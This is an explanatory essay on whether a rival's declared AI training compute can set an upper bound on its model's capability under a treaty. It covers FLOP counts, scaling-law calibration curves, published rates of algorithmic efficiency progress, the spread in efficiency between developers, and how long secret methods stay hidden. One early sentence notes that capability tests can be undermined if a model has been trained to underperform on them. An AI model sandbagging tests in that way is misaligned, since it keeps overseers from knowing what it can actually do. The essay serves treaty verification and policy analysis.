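# Whether declared training compute can put an upper limit on a rival's AI capability

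## What a compute declaration says about capability and what it leaves open

To train an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Models have tended to become more capable as training compute has grown, and some governments now use it to identify models that need oversight.

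Suppose two rival states sign a treaty not to build AI systems above some level of capability, and one of them declares how much compute it used to train its largest model. An inspector from the other state wants to know the most that model could do. The declared figure supports a reasonable guess. Whether it also supports an upper limit depends on how efficiently the developer turns compute into capability, which the declaration leaves out.

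### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP/s. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A single A100 would need more than half a million weeks at full speed to perform that many operations.

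For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count, including operations that the formula ignores, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token. For those, only the active parameters go into the formula.)

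A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed they actually reached. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models where both were possible and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Errors of that size are small compared with the uncertainty about efficiency. Whether a rival would declare honestly is a separate problem, and from here on we assume the declared figure is true.

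### Why governments count compute

A treaty would really be about capability, but compute is easier to measure. Testing capability requires a finished model, access to it, and some assurance that the developer has not trained it to underperform on the test. A developer can calculate compute from its plans before training starts, and has good reason to, since Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips alone for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million. A company that rents out chips can check the declared compute against its usage records without seeing the model's design or data. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a worse proxy for risk than capability, which is itself imperfect.

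Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose a compute limit for much the same reason. They would prefer an agreement that lets dangerous projects proceed only with an approved argument that the projects are safe. They judged that AI safety is too poorly understood for that to be a workable example, so they used a limit on training compute as a stand-in. They also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying any such limit.

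Some laws already use training compute as a threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the European Union's rule, which presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a Californian law for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Neither law depends on compute setting an upper limit on what a model below its threshold can do. The European article, for instance, lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute. Heim and Koessler recommend this sort of arrangement, with compute as a first filter and tests of the model itself deciding what happens next. Missing a few models at the first filter is acceptable if other checks catch them, but an inspector who has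 only the declared compute has no other check.

### Why more compute tends to give more capability

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and researchers call the size of their prediction errors the loss. As training compute increases, loss falls along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks people care about, but this link is looser. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and is an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task.

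Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how training compute affects scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 809 language models. Among models from the same period and developer, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but 80–90% of the differences among the very best ones.

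An inspector would want this relation as a calibration curve: a fitted line between compute and measured capability, drawn from models for which both are known, and valid for a stated date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply the ingredients. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 (March 2023) gets 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) gets 2.65, and then fitted

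capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Llama models. Each family shared one training recipe, so little besides compute changed within it. The average k was 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. But b keeps rising, because methods improve several-fold a year on most estimates, so a curve fitted to models from 2023 would badly underestimate the score of a model from 2026.

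### Efficiency as extra compute

The efficiency factor compares a developer's method with a stated reference method. It is the compute the reference method needs to reach a given capability, divided by the compute the developer needs to reach it. If the reference method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some score and the developer needs 10^25, the factor is 10. Multiplying the developer's actual training compute by this factor gives its effective compute, the amount the reference method would have needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, represents an improvement in method as a shift of the whole calibration curve to the left.

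If a developer's better methods add a constant d to the score at every level of compute C, the score is k log C + d, plus other fixed terms. Since d can be written as k log M for some number M, the score is also k log(M × C), plus the same fixed terms. The better methods therefore raise the score by as much as multiplying compute by M would, and M is the efficiency factor. Mertens and colleagues convert their estimates in this way. DeepSeek's models, for example, scored as if their developer had 2.3 times the compute of a small developer using its own methods.

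An efficiency factor means little without a stated baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the choice of reference algorithm, and that some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scales. For example, Epoch AI reports from the paper that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

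Nobody observes efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual in economics, the part of growth left over once economists have accounted for capital and labour. Estimating it means measuring a model's capability, subtracting what compute would explain, and attributing the rest to efficiency. Because the inspector cannot test the rival's model, they cannot work out the rival's efficiency factor from the declaration.

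### When a compute figure bounds capability

Write C for the declared compute, E for the efficiency factor and f for the reference method's calibration curve. Then

capability = f(E × C)

where f is increasing: more effective compute always gives more capability. Suppose the inspector knows that E is at most some number E_max. Then the rival's capability is at most f(E_max × C), and the declaration has produced a ceiling. Now suppose there is no such number. Pick any capability that the reference method would reach with enough compute, however much that is. Some value of E gets the rival there on the compute it declared. The declaration then rules out nothing. (The one exception is a scale that itself runs out. No model scores above 100% on an exam, but nobody needs an inspector to establish that.)

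Declared training compute can put an upper limit on a rival's AI capability only if the reader knows how efficiently the rival could have used it at best. Similarly, a driver's fuel receipts show how far the car could have gone only to someone who knows the best mileage it could get.

For a numerical case, take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the declared figure, and suppose that the reference method turns this much compute into a model scoring 1.77 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With their average value of k, three efficiency factors give three very different systems:

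| Efficiency factor | Effective compute (FLOP) | Capability score | A model with about that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 | GPT-4o (2024) |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.16 | o1-mini (2024) |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 2.54 | o3 (2025) |

The named models only mark places on the scale. The curve is also uncertain because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families, so a 100-fold increase in compute could add between 0.55 and 0.92.

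An inspector can also use the formula in reverse, which is often more useful. Suppose the treaty sets its capability limit at 2.40. On the assumptions above, the reference method would need about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP to reach that score, a little over 40 times what the rival declared. So the rival has broken the limit only if it is more than about 40 times as efficient as the reference method. Mertens and colleagues found that a single firm can train two models whose efficiency differs by more than that. But part of any such gap comes from the weaker model being unusually inefficient, and the inspector only needs to know how far a good developer can get ahead of a good reference method.

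The formula is too simple if efficiency, E, is a single multiplier for all amounts of compute, C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects that version because progress so far has favoured large training runs. If E varies with C, the inspector still needs a limit on efficiency, but only at the declared amount of compute. The paper sets out an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as far as there is training compute to exploit them. In that model, if compute is fixed, capability eventually stops rising however good the algorithms become. The model therefore includes the limit the inspector needs, but it does not settle whether such a limit exists in the actual world.

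### A best guess and two kinds of bound

It is easy to run together three claims an inspector might make about the rival's system.

- **A central estimate** is the capability the rival most likely has, given its declared compute and typical methods.
- **A bound with a stated probability** is a level that the rival's system stays under with, say, 95% probability.
- **A bound under any method** is a level that no system trained with that much compute could exceed, whatever the developer has invented.

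Suppose the inspector thinks the rival's factor is as likely to be above 2 as below it, and 95% likely to be below 15. With the figures used above, the central estimate is a score of 1.89 and the 95% bound is 2.22. The inspector cannot use these judgements to calculate a bound that holds whatever method the rival uses.

The claims also need different evidence. Data on typical developers is enough to support a central estimate. A 95% bound also requires the spread among developers and some reason to think the rival resembles the developers in the data, which is a strong assumption for a secretive state programme. No amount of data about existing models can show what an undiscovered method would achieve. That requires an argument about the limits of learning itself. When someone asserts that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP cannot do some dangerous thing, the only evidence may be that no such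 model has done it so far with the methods people have tried.

A treaty has to turn one of these claims into a rule by setting a trigger, the declared compute level at which it requires a response such as an inspection or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals whose thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A false alarm is a response to a developer whose system is within the agreed capability limit, and a missed violation is a system above that limit that triggers no response.

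With a capability limit of 2.40 and an inspection trigger at 10^26 FLOP, both errors can easily occur. A developer using the reference method who declares 2 × 10^26 FLOP has a system scoring about 2.05, well below the limit, but is inspected anyway. A developer with an efficiency factor of 100 who declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP has a system scoring 2.54, above the limit, but is not inspected. The second error becomes more common as methods improve, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold must be lowered once dangerous systems can be trained with less compute than it allows.

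## Making the central estimate from declared compute

To estimate what a rival's model can do, an inspector first picks a capability scale. They fit a calibration curve relating training compute to scores on that scale, then read off the score for the declared compute. Then they raise the score to account for developers' efficiency gains since the curve's date. Most of the difficulty is in this last step, because published rates of efficiency progress range from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

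### A scale for weak and strong models

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range. The first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is clearly better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. The combined score of Ho, Denain and colleagues gets round this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is:

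benchmark result = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 results from 179 models. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable capability scores, provided other models' results link their benchmarks. The fit used no information about compute or release dates, so the roughly straight-line rise in capability with the logarithm of compute is a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

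The units mean little by themselves. One way to interpret them is through the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. It gives GPT-4 (1.60) a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 (2.65) about three hours. Among the best models of their time, scores rose by about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, the public version of the scale, puts the rise at about 0.6, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

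A single score hides differences between subjects. The public index now uses larger units, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* had GPT-6 Astra in first place with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 164. Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra scored 170 on mathematics. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, developers can tune their models to them, and results vary with how the tester prompts the model and how long it may think. An inspector worried about one ability should expect the general score to be off by more than its error bars suggest.

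### Fitting the curve and reading off the figure

The slope of the calibration curve, k, comes from only twelve models, four from each of three Llama families. The inspector then sets the curve's height, b, so that it runs through the middle of the data for typical developers' models. A curve along the top of the data would instead estimate what a very good developer could get out of the same compute.

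*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score near the top of the range at each level of pre-training compute on six benchmarks. It uses data from about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason.) The paper also tests whether curves fitted to earlier models still hold for later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended share. In mathematics, the top scores at a given level of compute kept rising.

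A curve can become outdated for one subject while it still holds for another. The four stable tasks don't fit well with claims that methods improve several-fold every year, because later models should then have scored above the old curves. Part of the explanation may be that a benchmark near its maximum score has little room to show improvement.

Now suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector fitted their curve six months ago. Take again the curve on which 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives a score of 1.77. The declared figure is 3.8 times smaller, which lowers the score by 0.168 × ln(3.8), or 0.22. The uncorrected estimate is 1.55. (A curve fitted to models from 2026 would sit higher. The example depends only on the differences between scores.)

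### Published rates of efficiency progress

If methods improve by a factor r each year and the curve is t years old, a typical developer now has an efficiency factor of r^t compared with the curve. The inspector knows t but has to estimate r from past models.

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. After comparing about 90 versions of a scaling law on models left out of the fit, they used one in which each parameter and each token of data counts for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded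 to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2× to 6×. Epoch AI reports a later calculation on updated data that widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The 2024 study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so its estimate is a better guide to past progress than to the current rate.

Three estimates from 2025 measure ability on tasks instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's score and tracked the remainder over time. At fixed compute, scores among the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k gives a compute saving of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year, though the estimate ranged from 1× to 50× depending on which Llama family supplied k. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got 9×. Epoch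 AI lists two more results from the same project, 20× from an ordinary regression and 10× from directly comparing models.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI methods improve. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Actual horizons have grown faster than this relationship and the growth in compute would explain, and the paper attributes the rest to better methods. It estimates that these improvements are equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The estimate includes post-training, but the relationship between compute and horizon comes from only two model families.

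The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher divided models from 2023 to 2025 into bands by their score on a combined index. For each band, he plotted the smallest amount of compute that had reached it so far and measured how fast that record fell. The median band gave 16× a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgement gave about 60×. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

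In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his numbers might change from one day to the next. As one check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that took the same training compute but does much better on a general knowledge exam. Such comparisons among GPT models imply 2× to 5× a year.

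Newer work has produced lower numbers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained their own models instead of analysing other people's. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57× a year (1.49× to 1.65×), compared with the factor of 44 that the separate savings would give if they multiplied. Patel and Han list reasons why their figure is below 3× a year: their runs were tiny, they tested no synthetic data or post-training, and their benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

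Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and arrived at an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year. He gave half the weight to gains in running models, because he wanted to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. A treaty inspector needs the figure for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) raises a related problem with three well-known figures that cluster around 3× or 4×. Two are about training and one is about running a model, so their agreement is little reason for confidence.

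| Estimate | Rate per year | Interval | Correction to a curve six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 1.3× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 1.6× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) | 1.9× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | 2.4× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 3.2× |
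| MIRI, median band | 16× | none given | 4.0× |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 4.5× |

### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data. A model is useful for these estimates only if its compute, capability and release date are all known, and leading developers often don't disclose the compute. None of Scher's trend lines used more than eight models, and one band gave a rate of about 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

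The statistical models also tend to assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how estimates of progress can be biased when they aren't. If developers with better methods also use more data, a model that doesn't account for their methods attributes the gains to data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they can succeed without it, the model underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

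Nobody knows the direction of the bias in the actual data, but Whitfill found one hint. In experiments that hold methods fixed, loss falls with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, they overstated the growth rate roughly ninefold, and 3× a year would become about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. The criticism is a good reason to distrust narrow intervals, but it only weakly supports 1.13×, because estimates that fix the effect of compute within a single model family still find several-fold progress.

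Post-training has the opposite effect. Too few figures for post-training compute have been published to estimate a trend, so even studies that include some of its benefits mostly measure pre-training. The gains they miss could be large. Epoch AI cites one estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave a gain equivalent to about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Other individual post-training improvements were usually equivalent to 5 to 30 times the compute. These are one-off gains and do not convert easily into a yearly rate.

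The estimates also differ in what they measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the highest capability anyone has that comes from better methods. Catching up is probably easier, because the later developer knows that the goal is possible, may know how others got there, and can sometimes train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

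Mertens and colleagues found both patterns in one dataset. The least compute that a major developer used to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold in a little over two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Yet after allowing for differences between developers, the efficiency gain shared by the whole field was only 7.5× between the first and last periods in the data, or about 3.5× a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which alone could account for the whole rise in the top score.

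A critic objected that Scher's catch-up rate of 60× depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level, the next model to match it will look like a breakthrough. When Scher recalculated without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic accepted that they were not the main cause of the high estimate. The estimate still has other problems, because later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use.

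For a run of 10^25 FLOP, an inspector mostly needs to know how quickly the compute required to match an existing capability falls, since the largest runs have passed 10^26 and other developers will usually have reached the same capability already. Scher's trend lines follow the most efficient model at each date, but a central estimate is about a typical developer. His rate applies to typical developers only if the gap between them and the most efficient ones stays about the same. If that gap is widening, his rate is too high, and the 3.5× from Mertens and colleagues is a closer match.

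### Gains that grow with scale

All the rates above use a single multiplier for better methods, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every size they tried. The exception was the move from LSTMs to Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. The current version of the paper puts that advantage at 7.9 times at a weak level of performance and 29 times at a better one, slightly above the figures Epoch AI quoted.

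Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for large runs in 2023, gives an estimated total gain of 3,360×. Of this, a factor of 352 came from moving from LSTMs to early Transformers, and a factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both gains grow with the size of the run. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size make up 88% of the total. On this account, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is the growing benefit of two old ones as developers used more compute.

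The figure of 3,360× is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The LSTM experiments used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated their trend lines over roughly five orders of magnitude, which magnifies any small error in slope. They report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. However, they ran no experiments on data and left out post-training. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

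The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of growing models that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The series improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary modern Transformer stays constant at 2×, so its growth rate on that baseline is zero. The inspector's reference method is six months old and already uses a Transformer, so a growth rate much of which comes from replacing LSTMs probably overstates what a rival has gained since the curve's date.

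If new methods mostly help very large runs, a rate of progress measured at 10^26 FLOP will be too high for a developer at 10^25. This difference may not last, because developers choose which methods to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-term limit on compute they might keep getting better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A rate estimated while compute was growing freely could then be a poor guide to progress under a treaty cap.

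### Correcting a declaration of 10^25 FLOP

For the worked case, take Ho's 10× a year. It is a judgement and not a measurement, but it is the only figure in the table that tries to count all training compute, and it lies between the low estimates and the catch-up rates. Half a year at that pace is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The developer's effective compute is therefore

3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

and the score rises by 0.168 × ln(3.2), or 0.19, from 1.55 to 1.74. That is just below GPT-4o. On the time-horizon formula, the correction takes the model from tasks of about three minutes to tasks of about six.

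The choice of rate matters less when the curve is recent, as it is here. At 3.5× a year the factor would be 1.9, and at 20× it would be 4.5. Ho's 80% interval gives effective compute between 1.4 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with scores from 1.60 to 1.87. If the curve were two years old, the same interval would give a correction between 4× and 2,500×, with a central value of 100×. Refitting the curve every few months improves the estimate more than settling whether the rate is 6× or 16×, as long as enough developers still publish their compute.

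The score is also steadier than the compute factor, provided the inspector takes the rate and the slope, k, from the same fit. Ho, Denain and colleagues get 4× a year with k from the Llama 2 family and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. In units of capability at fixed compute, those rates are 0.26 and 0.40 a year, or 0.13 and 0.20 over six months, a difference of only 0.07. With a lower k, each unit of score corresponds to more compute, which raises the efficiency rate, but multiplying by the same k to convert back to score cancels most of the increase. Combining the 20× from Llama 3.1 with the slope from Llama 2 would give a six-month correction of 0.30, larger than either fit supports. The worked case also mixes sources, using Ho's 10× and an average slope, but its correction of 0.19 lies between those from the two families.

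Ho's interval reflects uncertainty about how fast the field as a whole is progressing. The developer that declared 10^25 FLOP may be well ahead of the field or well behind it, and the inspector could not determine which from a better estimate of the average rate.

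## How far above the average a secretive developer could be

Developers that publish their models get very different amounts of capability from the same compute. One that publishes nothing could get more than any of them, since it can read everyone else's papers and keep its own discoveries to itself. An inspector can measure the spread among published models, but can only estimate a secretive developer's lead indirectly, mainly from how long people have managed to keep valuable methods secret and how much methods improve in that time.

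### The spread among published models

Mertens and colleagues measured the visible differences with a regression on their 809 models, which came out between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The slope β is 0.789, which corresponds to the 2.2-fold rise in the odds for ten times the compute. The period effect covers improvements shared by the whole field. The developer effect is what one firm's models have in common after accounting for compute and period, and the model effect is the remainder. The efficiency factor for an effect is ten raised to the power of the effect divided by β. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so its factor is 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 61.

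The factor of 61 compares Microsoft with small developers, many of them non-profit. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 23 for the Chinese firm 01.AI. The median for the ten large developers is roughly 10, so Microsoft is only about six times as efficient as the median large developer. An inspector whose calibration curve is fitted to large developers' models would badly overstate the possible lead by using 61. The paper also finds weak evidence, not statistically significant, that firms specialising in small models get higher factors, so Microsoft's advantage may not carry over to a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

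Models from the same firm differ in efficiency about as much as firms do from each other. After a regression allowed for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th on the general exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the gap was 186-fold. The relevant distance for an upper bound is from the median to the 90th percentile. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, that distance is the square root of the full gap, or about 6.4 times on the general exam and 14 times in mathematics. Some of this spread is noise or tuning to the test, but an inspector who knew a firm's average efficiency exactly would still be unsure about its next model.

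At the top of the range, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This figure mostly reflects the enormous growth in compute between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, so it shouldn't be read as a limit on what a clever method can add. An inspector checking a declaration is comparing developers that used the same amount of compute, and compute explains none of the difference between them.

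Efficiency factors can also be large among big models. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. On that shallower slope, the gap between xAI and Meta is equivalent to about 50 times the compute. This estimate is rough because each developer has only a few models in the sample and xAI's compute is an outsider's estimate. GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute by OpenAI's standards. Compared with Llama 2 70B's position among Meta's models, its model effect lowered its log-odds by 1.3, while compute raised them by 2.9. Part of that reduction may come from fitting one slope to both small and large models. The frontier result does support the narrower claim that no developer in the data had achieved the top score with little compute and a much better method.

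### Developers that publish nothing

The data are weakest for the developers most likely to have secrets. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers is not statistically significant, and the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates. The main regression also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because outsiders don't know how much compute they use when answering. Reasoning was a secret at one firm before it spread, so the sample omits the clearest recent example of a hidden method. Including the ten models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but scale was still the main factor.

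Firms also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, which keeps their methods fairly similar and narrows the published spread. A closed state programme can read the same papers without sharing its own ideas, so it could be further above the average than any published developer. It could also be below the average, because its researchers can't discuss their problems with anyone outside, but an upper bound has to allow for the possibility that it does well.

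### What a month of secrecy is worth

A hidden lead is an efficiency advantage over the best publicly known methods that a developer has not disclosed. Its length is the time public methods will take to reach the same efficiency. If public methods improve by a factor r each year, a lead of m months is worth

hidden-lead factor = r^(m/12)

| Lead | At 3.5× a year | At 10× a year | At 200× a year |
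|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3× | 1.6× | 3.0× |
| 6 months | 1.9× | 3.2× | 14× |
| 1 year | 3.5× | 10× | 200× |
| 4 years | 150× | 10,000× | 1.6 billion× |

The rates come from the published estimates, and 200× is the top of Scher's interval. The choice of rate changes the answer by a factor of two or three for leads of a few months, but by a factor of ten million for a lead of four years. The largest entry is hard to believe. The formula assumes that progress continues at the same pace for as long as the secret lasts, which is reasonable over six months but a poor assumption over several years.

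A hidden lead multiplies the advantage that the best public methods already have over typical ones. In the worked case, a typical developer that declares 10^25 FLOP scores 1.74. A developer would have to be about 50 times as efficient as the typical one to exceed a treaty limit of 2.40. If the best public methods are 6.4 times as efficient as typical ones, in line with the 90th-percentile model above, and efficiency improves 10× a year, a further lead of 2.5 months brings the total advantage to about 10 times and the score to 2.13. A lead of a year brings the advantage to 64 times, which puts the developer over the limit. The inspector's answer therefore depends on whether a rival could stay ahead for months or for years.

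### Why most leads in AI have been short

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated how far ahead insiders are. He judged that access to a leading company's private information would be worth as much to him as 2.5 months of future public information, including rumours. This was close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

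This concerns the value of inside knowledge to one well-connected safety researcher, not efficiency, and Shlegeris thinks algorithms have historically been the least important part of that knowledge. Converting it to a factor of 1.6 gives a plausible number for an open, gossipy industry, but it would be a mistake to use that number as a limit for a closed programme.

His examples of particular secrets suggest somewhat longer leads. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten. At 10× a year, those delays correspond to factors of 3.8 and 6.8. A delay before release overstates the lead if competitors make the same discovery in the meantime. According to Shlegeris, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say how to balance model size against training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Such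 parallel discovery shortens one firm's lead over another, but an inspector who built a reference method from published papers would still have been behind all three.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas spread after that. Researchers gossip, change employers, and work out competitors' methods from public hints. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute.

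In both cases the imitators started after a public release. A developer breaching a treaty would have strong reason not to announce its success, so nobody would know there was anything to reproduce. The evidence on copying is therefore reassuring about secret methods used in public products, but much less so when the model is also secret.

A developer's methods can still leak if it doesn't announce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, drew on the help of twenty experts and lists 44 ways outsiders might obtain a developer's methods. A lone amateur with a budget of $1,000 could use several of them, such as exposed passwords and former employees. Methods are harder to lock away than a trained model, which is an enormous file that a company can keep on a few servers, because a method may fit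 in a sentence. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

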